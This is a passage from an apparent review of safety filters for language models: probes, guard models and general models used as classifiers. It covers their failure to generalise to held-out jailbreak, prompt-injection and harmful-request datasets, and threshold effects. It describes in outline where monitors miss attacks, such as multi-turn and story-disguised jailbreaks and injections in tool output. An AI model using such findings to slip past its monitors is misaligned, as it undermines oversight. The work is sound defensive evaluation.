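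### Results on 105,000 prompts

Fomin gathered 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts, and 47% of the prompts are malicious. The attacks include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in material the model processes, and attempts to extract secret information. He merged one small dataset into a closely related one, which left 17 to hold out. Six of these contain only attacks, five contain only harmless prompts, and six contain both.

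The filters were linear probes on the vector of a single token near the end of the prompt. These are the AUROC scores for the four main backbones:

| Backbone | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

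(The last two scores differ by 16.9 points, not 16.5, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.)

For Llama, the share of pairs in which a harmless prompt scores above a malicious one rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. Scores fell most for the two smallest backbones, but a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.910 on held-out datasets, about the same as the one with 8 billion.

Part of the gap may come from how Fomin computed AUROC. A dataset that contains only attacks has no harmless prompts to rank them against, so he pooled the scores from all 17 held-out datasets, each scored by a different head. If one head generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even if both heads rank their own prompts well. The best threshold varied from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets, so such differences probably contributed. But ranking was also poor within some datasets. In the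 six that contain both kinds of prompt, AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

Six datasets come with official test sets, which allow a direct comparison of accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar sources. The results are for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Dataset | Malicious (%) | Accuracy with the dataset in training (%) | Accuracy with it left out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Mosscap | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 |
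| Qualifire | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Enron | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Deepset | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| SafeGuard | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 |

Jayavibhav lost the most, although half of its prompts are harmless. A classifier can't label the prompts in a mixed dataset just by recognising the dataset, so single-label datasets don't fully explain the losses. A mixed dataset can still have its own regularities, such as a phrase that recurs in its attacks.

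Cross-validation does not predict which datasets a probe will do poorly on. On InjecAgent, where attacks arrive in a software tool's output, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of attacks and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. Small design choices also had large effects, which could help on one dataset and hurt on another. Reading Llama's vector four tokens later raised detection from 43% to 65% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but lowered it from 71% to 29% on LLMail.

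A more flexible head did not help either. A small neural network on the same Llama vectors had a pooled AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.912 for the linear head.

### Coefficients that depend on one dataset

Fomin replaced Llama's embeddings with the output of a sparse autoencoder to find out which features a head relies on. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a vector as a long list of features. This one has 131,072 features, of which only about 47 are active for any token. Researchers hope each feature has a single meaning that people can recognise.

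He then measured how well each feature's weight in the head survives the removal of a dataset. If w_j is the weight of feature j after training on everything, and w_j^(−i) is its weight after training without dataset i, the retention is

r_j = minᵢ w_j^(−i) / w_j.

A value near 1 means that the weight hardly changes whichever dataset is missing. Fomin counts a feature as a dataset shortcut if the value is below 0.5. Here is an invented example with only two removals:

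| Feature | Weight, all data | Without Enron | Without Mosscap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office email style | −2.0 | −0.3 | −2.1 | 0.15 |
| Request to ignore earlier instructions | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 0.80 |
| Request for a password | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The email feature counted as evidence of harmlessness almost entirely because of Enron. The request to ignore instructions kept most of its weight in both cases.

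A weakness of the measure is that low retention can mean either a shortcut or a genuine feature that the classifier can learn from only one dataset. Mosscap, for example, consists of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password. The password feature may be a good sign of an attack and still lose its weight when Mosscap is left out, because no other dataset contains this kind of attack. Mosscap accounted for more of the low-retention features in the experiment than any other dataset.

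Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) fell below 0.5 for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. The Llama figure depends heavily on the cut-off, ranging from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 were much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so simply comparing how often each feature occurs in the two classes would not have flagged them.

Deleting all the low-retention features only lowered average AUROC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866, because the classifier relied on other features instead. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts he identified cause the gap.

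In a separate test, Fomin trained a linear classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time with the sparse features and 89.1% with Llama's ordinary embeddings, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A head on a frozen backbone can therefore easily use a prompt's source as well as its meaning, though this test doesn't prove that the safety probe does.

### Attempts to remove the dataset signal

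Fomin tried several standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its training sources. The figures are changes in overall leave-one-dataset-out performance, in points:

| Method | Change |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets more weight (two versions) | −1.0, −0.5 |
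| Give each kind of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance the two labels (two versions) | 0.0, −0.1 |
| Delete the 22 low-retention features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

Removing directions, which means subtracting from every embedding the part that lies along them, is the most informative of these. Removing the dataset directions raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the dataset directions must also carry some evidence about attacks. For instance, the format of a tool's output helps to identify InjecAgent and may also help the head interpret what the output contains, in which case deleting the format information removes both uses.

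Fomin did a limited search for better settings and, for the method with a second network, found none that gave stable gains. The results rule out easy fixes within this collection, but a more varied collection might still work.

### Guard models at the same false-positive rate

Fomin also compared the Llama probe with published filters. Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier for jailbreaks and injected instructions. Llama Guard 3 is a guard model, meaning a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. The third competitor is Llama 3.1 8B itself, asked for a verdict without any labelled examples. To make the comparison fair, he set the probe's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless prompts as each competitor:

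| Detector | False positives (%) | Harmful requests caught (%) | Jailbreaks caught (%) | Hidden instructions caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 |
| Probe | 0.4 | 45.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0 | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 |
| Probe | 3.0 | 63.9 | 55.6 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly | 4.4 | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 |
| Probe | 4.4 | 67.0 | 62.7 | 64.9 |

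On hidden instructions, at matched false-positive rates, the probe caught 20.5% and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%, so the paper's introduction is wrong to say that the probe leads all three filters. The probe leads the other two by a wide margin, but Llama Guard was not designed for hidden instructions, and the probe had trained on other hidden-instruction datasets.

The last two rows both use Llama as the backbone. Llama caught more harmful requests when prompted directly than the probe did using Llama's vectors. The backbone therefore held information about harmful requests that the probe, trained on 16 datasets, did not use. The probe caught more hidden instructions. In a smaller test of four prompts, detection of hidden instructions ranged from 11% to 93% depending on the wording, and false positives from 0.5% to 18.9%.

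### Harmful wording without harmful meaning

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes of this kind learn surface patterns instead of harmfulness. They trained heads on one harmless dataset and one harmful one, so that the source of a prompt gave away its label completely. With the harmless instructions in Alpaca as one half of the training data, the results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

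| Harmful half of the training data | Accuracy on familiar data (%) | Dolly, harmless (%) | HarmBench, harmful (%) | AdvBench, harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |

A head that labeled everything harmless would score 100% on Dolly and 0% on the two harmful sets, and the scores in the second row are close to that. With the 70-billion-weight Llama and the same training data, the head caught only 0.5% of HarmBench. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, not AUROC, so the choice of threshold may explain some of the failure. After Shire and Kim's model updates, for example, thresholds stopped working even though the ranking of prompts stayed intact.

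The variety of the training data seems to matter a good deal. When Fomin trained a probe on the same Llama model with the 16 datasets other than AdvBench, it caught 90.8% of AdvBench. Some of this success depended on training with HarmBench, which resembles AdvBench. When he left out both, detection on the two together fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

Wang and colleagues then tried to separate the effects of wording and meaning. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that instructions for making a weapon became instructions for making bread. A head that detected harmful meaning should label the new prompts harmless. Across three models and four datasets, the heads labeled only 8% to 37% of them harmless.

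GPT-4o then reworded these innocent prompts. For Llama and AdvBench, the share labelled correctly rose from 20.6% to 96.0%. The team concludes that the heads had learned the style of the harmful instructions.

The rewording test lacks a control because the harmful prompts were not reworded too, which would have shown whether the heads could still recognise them. Heads in the earlier test classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, including harmful ones, and the same tendency would produce a high score on any set of harmless prompts in an unfamiliar style. The result with unchanged grammar is stronger evidence, because there the heads flagged prompts about bread as harmful. It also agrees with another test, in which they flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained dangerous-sounding words.

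The paper's comparison with word counts is less convincing. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was at least 84% accurate, and usually more than 95%, on data from the datasets it was trained on. This shows that the datasets are easy to tell apart by their wording, but it doesn't show that the probes rely on the same words.

When Wang and colleagues asked the backbones directly whether prompts were safe, the answers were right for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in two harmless and two harmful datasets. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. But they report no such result for the innocent copies of harmful prompts, so it is unclear how the models would have handled the cases that misled the probes.

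Anthropic's bioweapon detectors and McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probes transferred much better. In both projects, a language model wrote the harmful and harmless training examples following a common plan, so the head could rely less on source or style to predict the label.

### From short prompts to very long ones

A filter can also fail because prompts are much longer than those it was trained on. Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on prompts of mostly fewer than 10,000 tokens and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000, with the request placed before, after or among large amounts of code.

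These are the error rates for different ways of combining the tokens' scores. The last row is Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a filter through a written instruction:

| Method | Short attacks missed (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | Long harmless prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
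| Highest attention-weighted average of ten tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

Attention was meant to prevent harmless text from outweighing a harmful passage, but it failed because the small weights on harmless tokens add up. Suppose a probe gives each of 20 harmful tokens 100 times as much weight as a harmless one. The harmful passage then receives 67% of the total weight among 1,000 harmless tokens (2,000 of 3,000 units), but only 0.2% among 900,000 (2,000 of 902,000).

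Taking the highest moving average solves this but causes many more false alarms on long prompts. The best compromise is to apply attention within a sliding ten-token window and keep the highest result. A window inside the harmful passage contains no harmless tokens, however long the rest of the prompt is.

This change of pooling achieved almost all the improvement that training on long prompts would have, and that training required 22 times the resources. The backbone was the same throughout, so its vectors already contained the evidence. The team chose this probe after comparing the test results, so its figures may be slightly optimistic.

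Better pooling also cut the share of published jailbreaks missed from 70.5% with the simple average to 2.4%. But the chosen probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, although the training data included such attacks, and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly, missed 14% and 21%, respectively.

### Asking the backbone before reading it

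If the backbone encodes more relevant information than the head extracts, adding a question to the input may make that information available where the head reads. Tillman and Mossing (2025) call this prompted probing in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. It works like Anthropic's suffix probe, with an added instruction such as a request to judge whether the passage contains violence.

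The two OpenAI researchers used a version of GPT-4o and 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment and violence. They trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, then trained on single messages and tested on conversations. For both categories and both shifts, prompted probes did at least as well on the unfamiliar data as plain probes with the same score on familiar data. The paper presents these results mainly as plots, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

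With enough labelled examples, a prompted probe was also better than GPT-4o's own yes-or-no answer. Adding that answer as an input to the head did not substantially improve results. Tillman and Mossing did not fine-tune GPT-4o for comparison, but they mention that a much smaller fine-tuned model, trained on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on the same categories. This result is anecdotal, but it goes against the idea that a large frozen backbone is always the better choice.

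David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested which part of the added instruction helps. They used 13 datasets, nine of which contain attacks, and held out one at a time. Some instructions asked the model only to read the message carefully. Others asked it to classify the message as malicious or benign, or as A or B with no explanation of what the letters meant. The table shows changes from a probe with no added text, averaged over the datasets with attacks:

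| Added instruction | AUROC, Llama / Qwen / Gemma (points) | Attacks caught at 1% false positives, Llama / Qwen / Gemma (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | −0.4 / +0.8 / +0.6 | −9.1 / +4.7 / +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 / +1.2 / +2.7 | −8.4 / +4.2 / +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 / +0.6 / +3.2 | +19.6 / +4.5 / +24.2 |

The meaningless labels improved AUROC about as much as the real ones. At a 1% false-positive rate, which is closer to how a filter operates, the real labels helped much more than the meaningless ones on Llama and somewhat more on Gemma. A developer who looked only at AUROC would conclude that the wording of the labels doesn't matter.

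It is unclear why asking the model to choose between A and B helps. David and Fomin suggest that the added text makes attacks from different datasets point in a common direction in the embedding space. On Gemma, they left out one source of attacks, computed the direction from harmless to malicious prompts, and used it to rank prompts from the omitted source. Adding text raised AUROC from 0.74 to about 0.93. But any text had this effect, even a remark about the ocean, so the effect can't explain why asking for a classification helps more than other text. Llama already scored 0.93 without added text and still gained 3.8 points in the main test.

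The instruction raised Llama's average AUROC on held-out datasets from 0.898 to 0.936, still well below the 0.996 that Fomin's earlier study found in cross-validation. The two studies pool scores differently, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Heads that combine all the tokens also improved. Across three models, two layers each and four kinds of pooling, 110 of 120 combinations with added text beat the same probe without it.

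### Reading several layers

A head can also draw on more than one layer. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) fitted a linear probe to every layer of nine models with 1.2 to 70 billion weights, then trained a second small classifier to combine the layers' scores. On test prompts from the seven benchmarks used in training, the combined probes had an average AUROC of 0.954, against 0.941 for the best single layer. Their own method, which summarises how the scores change from layer to layer, reached 0.955 and caught 7.9 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts than the best single layer at a false-positive rate of 3%.

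All the methods scored about 0.07 lower on the three hardest benchmarks. The combined linear probes scored 0.886 and the best single layer 0.868. Using several layers gave a small and fairly steady gain, but these prompts still came from familiar sources.

Sim and Park also left out one benchmark at a time. They report that linear boundaries optimised on the training data separated the classes more sharply on that data, but a simpler rule was more reliable on the hardest benchmarks when these were left out. The simpler rule uses only the average vector of each class, so it has fewer ways to fit the peculiarities of the training sets.

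Fomin's results don't support this as a general remedy. A rule based on distances to class averages was 76.0% accurate on his held-out datasets, against 81.8% for the ordinary linear head. It did better on Enron's harmless emails (92.7% against 82.6%) but caught less than half as many of LLMail's attacks. His collection mixes very different kinds of attack, which a single average may describe poorly. His figures also depend on a threshold, whereas Sim and Park discuss how well the classes stay separated.

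### A three-way comparison on held-out datasets

Few studies test frozen embeddings, fine-tuned models and prompted models on the same held-out safety datasets. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) does so for a related task, predicting whether a guard model's decision is correct. The Microsoft team trained models to do this because a company may not be allowed to read its customers' prompts. The predictor receives the prompt and the guard model's decision. Since that decision is either safe or unsafe, knowing whether it is correct also gives the right label, so the results can be read as those of safety filters that see another filter's decision.

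The team held out each of 13 datasets in turn and tested three approaches:

- In-context learning gave GPT-5.4 an instruction and ten solved examples.
- The embedding approach trained a small neural network on frozen vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.
- Fine-tuning used LoRA on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

The figures are average accuracies in per cent. The second column gives the accuracy of simply trusting the guard model:

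| Guard model | Trust it | Embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama 8B | Fine-tuned Qwen 7B | Fine-tuned Phi-4 14B | GPT-5.4, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 58 | 72.6 | 64.3 | 72 | 73.4 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68 | 70.6 | 65.2 | 69.7 | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69 | 70.3 | 68.4 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 81.5 |

The frozen embeddings beat the fine-tuned Llama model every time, roughly matched the fine-tuned Qwen, and lost to the fine-tuned Phi-4 every time. Whether fine-tuning did better therefore depended on the backbone. No backbone was tested both frozen and fine-tuned, so the study can't isolate the effect of tuning. The embedding approach also used more of the data for training, 80% against 60%.

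Differences of one or two points mean little here. To protect privacy, Faulkner and colleagues also tried reducing each embedding to a string of bits with added noise. For the third guard model, these degraded embeddings scored 72.1%, higher than the intact embeddings at 70.3%.

GPT-5.4 did best or tied for best in each row, with its weights unchanged. It found 72% of Granite Guardian's errors, compared with 49% for the embeddings and 59% for Phi-4. This fits the pattern in question answering, where prompted models' performance dropped less on new datasets than that of models trained on a single dataset. But GPT-5.4 is the most capable model in the comparison, and the datasets are public, so its pretraining data may have included some of them.

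These experiments show that a head can learn shortcuts even when its backbone is frozen. Feature distortion can't explain the probes' failures, because no task training changed their backbones. The heads relied on clues to a prompt's source or style, which the pretrained embeddings contained alongside information about harm. Last-layer retraining had already shown that a head can ignore useful features in its backbone, but there the backbone had been fine-tuned on data with the shortcut. A frozen backbone can help a probe classify unfamiliar prompts accurately only if the head's training data favor features that also work on those prompts. None of these studies fine-tuned the probed backbone for comparison, so they leave open whether fine-tuning would have made the failures worse.

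## Specialised guard models compared with general-purpose models

Guard models are fine-tuned for safety filtering, whereas a general-purpose model can act as a filter with only a written instruction. Several public benchmarks compare the two as finished products, which differ in backbone, size, training data and policy, so a win for either kind doesn't show what fine-tuning contributed. Some of the detailed results are more informative about the effect of fine-tuning than the rankings are.

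### A yes-or-no question to a general model

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, ranked eleven systems on BELLS, a benchmark for filters that screen prompts. It contains 330 plainly harmful prompts, 330 harmless ones and 330 borderline ones, along with more than 5,000 prompts that use jailbreak techniques. The main score is

score = ¼ D_plain + ¼ D_disguised + ½ (1 − FPR),

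where D_plain and D_disguised are the shares of plain and disguised harmful prompts that the filter catches, and FPR is the false-positive rate on harmless, undisguised prompts. A filter that flags everything scores 0.5, and so does one that flags nothing.

Six of the systems were general models, which received a short instruction to answer 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. The other five were products offered as filters:

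| System | Type | Plain harmful caught (%) | Disguised harmful caught (%) | False positives (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6 | 86.8 | 1.5 | 0.926 |
| Grok 2 | General | 84.0 | 89.0 | 7.2 | 0.896 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6 | 89.6 | 6.2 | 0.890 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General | 80.7 | 82.7 | 11.5 | 0.851 |
| DeepSeek V3 | General | 76.4 | 60.5 | 0.7 | 0.839 |
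| Mistral Large | General | 87.0 | 64.4 | 10.6 | 0.825 |
| NeMo | Filter | 86.2 | 79.5 | 18.9 | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | Filter | 66.5 | 77.8 | 10.1 | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | Filter | 0.2 | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.700 |
| LangKit | Filter | 23.6 | 54.9 | 6.3 | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | Filter | 4.9 | 54.5 | 0.6 | 0.646 |

(The paper's summary table seems to have the headings of its two detection columns swapped, because the column headed as adversarial matches the detailed results for plain prompts. The version here corrects this, which doesn't affect the scores.)

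Every general model scored higher than every filter, and Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that detecting varied misuse requires general ability more than specialised training. However, the lowest-scoring general model, Mistral Large (0.825 ± 0.037), and the highest-scoring filter, NeMo (0.820 ± 0.075), differ by well within the margin of error. NeMo also works by giving a general model, GPT-3.5, a more elaborate prompt, so it isn't an example of specialised training.

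LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught more than half of the disguised prompts but almost no plain ones. Both are designed to detect jailbreaks or injected instructions, so they may be working as intended when they miss a plainly harmful question. Mariaccia and colleagues included them because a deployed filter has to handle every kind of misuse. These results are a good reason not to use LLM Guard as the only filter, but weak evidence about whether specialised training generalises.

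Llama Guard 4 is a fairer comparison because Meta built it to recognise harmful content. The team tested it only on plain prompts, where it caught an average of 63% across the harm categories, less than any general model. But it caught 47% of requests for expert advice, while no general model caught more than 30%. The developers of these systems probably disagree about which advice is harmful.

Two choices may have favoured the general models. GPT-4 helped to label the prompts, and the team left out Meta's general Llama models because they failed to answer the yes-or-no question more than half the time.

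A model may also answer a prompt that it recognises as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts that it had classified as harmful in a separate test, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A separate yes-or-no check for harm can therefore add protection, even when the same model performs it.

### False alarms and cost

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested 33 systems, including newer general models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran each specialised filter only on its main task, apart from Lakera Guard, which covers several. These are the medians for each group, most of them calculated here from the results for individual systems:

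| Task | General models | Caught (%) | False positives (%) | Specialised filters | Caught (%) | False positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 9 | 89.5 | 0.3 | 15 | 89.0 | 0.3 |
| Jailbreaks | 14 | 79.6 | 14.2 | 5 | 63.4 | 50.4 |
| Injected instructions | 14 | 56.9 | 2.0 | 5 | 62.9 | 0.4 |

Guard models and general-purpose models performed similarly on undisguised harmful requests. Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard-8B caught the most, 94.9%, and flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts. Two general-purpose models had detection rates that did not differ significantly from Qwen3Guard-8B's. Zero false positives out of 300 is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of 1.3%, or 13,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts.

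The typical general-purpose model caught more jailbreaks than the typical specialised guard and raised far fewer false alarms. Lakera Guard caught the most of any system, 95.3%, but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. These were ordinary questions in jailbreak wrappers, and flagging them counts as an error in the benchmark. LLM Guard flagged every prompt in one unusual text format, whether or not the request was harmful. A developer who wants to block all jailbreak attempts, whatever they ask for, would consider many of these alarms correct.

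The dedicated filters did better on one of the four jailbreak datasets, a public collection of prompts people had used in practice. Their median detection rate there was 91.8%, compared with 73.1% for the general models. This dataset had no verified harmless prompts for measuring false alarms, and the filters' developers may have trained on it.

Two specialised filters were best at detecting injected instructions. PIGuard caught 92.1% with a false positive rate of 0.3%, and Lakera Guard caught 95.6% with a false positive rate of 14.4%. No general model caught more than 69.2%. However, the general models were asked about harm, not injections. Fomin's results for Llama varied widely with the wording of the question, so asking about injections might close much of this gap.

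General models are usually slower and often more expensive than specialised guards. In the jailbreak and injection tests, GPT-5.2 took 1.25 seconds per prompt and cost $1.05 per thousand prompts, while PIGuard took 0.21 seconds and cost $0.07. The open model gpt-oss-120b cost $0.14 but took 2.46 seconds.

### Size and safety tuning

Most of the specialised jailbreak detectors are far smaller than the general-purpose models. Prompt Guard 2 has versions with 22 and 86 million weights, while gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion. Some of the general models' lead could therefore come from size. Anthropic's comparison within one model family is better evidence about the effect of size, because all its detectors learned the same task. In that comparison, the larger backbones did better.

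Waibl and colleagues found that, within families of general-purpose models, newer or larger versions mainly raised fewer false alarms. The false-positive rate on jailbreaks fell in five of six pairs, but detection also fell in three of those five. Ministral 14B flagged 9.7% of harmless prompts and caught 68.3% of attacks, while the 3B version flagged 29.3% and caught 74.4%. This is probably still an improvement, because if the model produced an adjustable score, a developer could accept some more false alarms to catch more attacks.

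The closest comparison to a controlled test of fine-tuning is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a version that OpenAI tuned for safety classification. On undisguised harmful requests, the tuned version caught 89.0% and the original caught 61.9%, and both produced almost no false positives.

The original model gave no usable verdict on 276 of the 1,400 prompts, and its detection rate excludes them. Even if all 276 were harmful and counted as caught, the rate would rise only to about 71%. Tuning for the task therefore seems to have helped on a benchmark that neither model's developer had made, contrary to the claim that it adds little. The size of the gain is less certain because Waibl and colleagues gave the general models only a short instruction and kept their reasoning to a minimum.

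### Newly written prompts

Guard models may do well on public benchmarks because their developers trained on the same or similar prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 newly written ones. Most of the new prompts place a request in a plausible professional setting, such as research or business, instead of asking for something openly harmful.

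Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell 57.2 points, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The other nine models also did worse on the new prompts. Young tabulates the gap for eight of them, and it ranges from 6.5 to 45.6 points.

These gaps are partly due to the mix of prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that flags nothing would therefore score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. The last two columns below remove this effect by estimating the share of harmful prompts each model caught. They assume that each model handled the ten harmless new prompts as well as the other harmless ones:

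| Guard model | Accuracy, public (%) | Accuracy, new (%) | Gap (points) | Harmful caught, public (%, estimate) | Harmful caught, new (%, estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | 50 | 49 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 59 | 50 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 22 | 19 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 33 | 25 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 83 | 44 |
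| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 49 | 23 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.6 | 49 | 19 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 85 | 38 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 91 | 30 |

The mix explains nearly all of the gap for Llama Guard 3 8B, which caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, but none of the large losses of the three most accurate models. Young singles out Granite Guardian 3.2 5B for generalising best, but that model caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and misclassified about a third of the harmless ones.

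With 145 new prompts, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 8 points. Granite Guardian's 6.5-point gap could therefore be due to chance, but Qwen3Guard's is too large for that. It is less certain how well the prompts represent real use. Young concedes that they may favour styles of attack expected to succeed, and 75 of the 145 come from two categories.

Young suggests overlap between training data and public benchmarks as a cause but does not claim to have proved it. The newness of the prompts does not seem to be enough to explain Qwen3Guard's difficulty in Young's test. In the tests by Waibl and colleagues, about 680 of the 1,100 harmful requests were also new, and Qwen3Guard-8B missed only about 56 of the 1,100, so it caught at least 91% of the new ones. Those prompts were unambiguously harmful by design, which suggests that the difficulty in Young's test came more from indirect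 wording or from a different definition of harm.

A benchmark can also favour a filter related to the model that wrote its prompts, even if the filter has never seen them. A model derived from Mistral had written some of the test prompts used by Waibl and colleagues, and in the first run the small Mistral model Ministral 3B led by a wide margin, with a detection rate of about 97%. After a different model paraphrased those prompts, Ministral 3B's rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

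### What each filter counts as harmful

In one of Young's new prompts, the user claims to work for a supplier and asks how to access a company's vendor database. The question could be part of a fraud, but many companies would want their chatbot to answer it. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed almost perfectly, so they applied a consistent standard, but the guard models' developers may have used a different one in training.

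The same problem affects a result in *GuardNet*, by Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026). They report that an existing detector, protectai-v2, had an F1 score of 1.000 on 50 prompts that partly overlapped with public data, and 0.000 on the 200 prompts of JBB-Behaviors. They interpret this as memorisation followed by a complete failure to generalise.

The harmful half of JBB-Behaviors, however, consists of direct requests with no jailbreak or injected instruction, such as one for a program that secretly uses other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The detector protectai-v2 appears, from its name, to come from Protect AI, the company behind LLM Guard. Waibl and colleagues test LLM Guard only on jailbreaks and injections. If protectai-v2 was built only to detect these attacks, it should flag almost nothing in JBB-Behaviors, and its score of zero is not evidence that it fails to generalise.

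### Different thresholds

GuardNet, a filter made of small recurrent networks with 47 million weights combined, had an F1 score of 0.714 on JBB-Behaviors. Two general-purpose models scored higher when asked directly, with 0.828 for Mistral 7B and 0.807 for Llama 3.1 8B. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Half of these prompts are harmful, so flagging every prompt would score 0.667. GuardNet flagged 53% of the harmless prompts.

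The threshold also greatly affected GuardNet's results on the 50 partly leaked prompts, where raising it from 0.5 to 0.65 increased F1 from 0.77 to 0.92. Neves and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold on the test data makes a filter look better than it is.

Evaluation settings can change how models rank on a benchmark. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", for prompts that are neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. Waibl and colleagues counted this label as harmful. Counting it as safe would have lowered Qwen3Guard-8B's detection rate from 94.9% to 82.3% and moved the model from first place to sixteenth of 24. For general-purpose models, the wording of the instruction has a similar effect. A longer instruction lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 93.9% to 86.1% but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 74.5% to 84.5%.

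Thresholds may also explain why some smaller guard models beat larger ones in Young's test. Llama Guard 3 1B was 59.9% accurate overall, compared with 48.4% for the 8B version, and Young suggests that smaller models may generalise better. But the 1B model was wrong on 36% of the harmless prompts and the 8B model on only 3%, so the smaller model may have scored higher because it flagged more prompts. Since 65% of the test prompts were harmful, a filter that flagged everything would have been more accurate than seven of the ten guard models. Fomin's comparison of a probe with guard models avoided this problem by matching their false-positive rates, which none of these product benchmarks did.

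### Fine-tuning on more kinds of input

A guard model that fails on unfamiliar input may need more varied training data rather than less fine-tuning. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UNIGUARD* with Qwen3Guard-0.6B, a small guard model trained to label prompts and answers. They took 1,000 cases from publicly available safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each one as a longer conversation, a log of an AI agent using tools, and a log of several agents working together. They then fine-tuned the guard model on all the versions.

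Besides the usual classification loss, they added a contrastive loss that brings the embeddings of different versions of the same case closer together. For an input i and another version p of the same case, the loss is

−log [ exp(zᵢ · z_p / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ) ],

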